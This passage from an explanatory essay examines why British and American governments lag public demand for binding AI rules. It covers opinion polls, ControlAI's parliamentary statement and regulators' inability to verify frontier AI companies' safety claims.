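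Britain has a similar gap, so American institutions cannot be the whole explanation. Perrigo (2025), in *Brits Want to Ban 'Smarter Than Human' AI*, reported on a poll showing that the public wanted much stricter AI rules than the government did. A British government with a majority in the House of Commons does not face a presidential veto or conflicting state laws. Yet Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* records that ministers told the House of Lords in January 2026 that they would still rely on existing regulators, advised by the AI Security Institute, a government research body.

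Pressure to regulate AI has grown inside Parliament. ControlAI persuaded 125 members of the two houses to sign a statement calling for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an evaluation on the Effective Altruism Forum. That is fewer than one in ten members, though some who did not sign may agree. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* reported that the campaign also urged the prime minister to resist American pressure. A smaller country may hesitate to regulate mostly American companies when the White House objects, even if its own voters want it to.

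Evidence on public opinion mostly weighs against another possible explanation for the gap, that people want rules in principle but distrust the government to enforce them. According to Government Technology, University of Maryland researchers found that majorities of Republicans and Democrats supported proposed AI regulations, and their director, Steven Kull, concluded that people were wary of regulation but more wary of uncontrolled AI.

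Doubts about whether officials can do the job may matter more within government. A main finding of the national security survey was that the government cannot verify leading AI companies' claims about their systems. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary would have to recognise an imminent catastrophe before ordering a company to stop. Without independent technical staff, the secretary might have to rely on the company's account of the danger.
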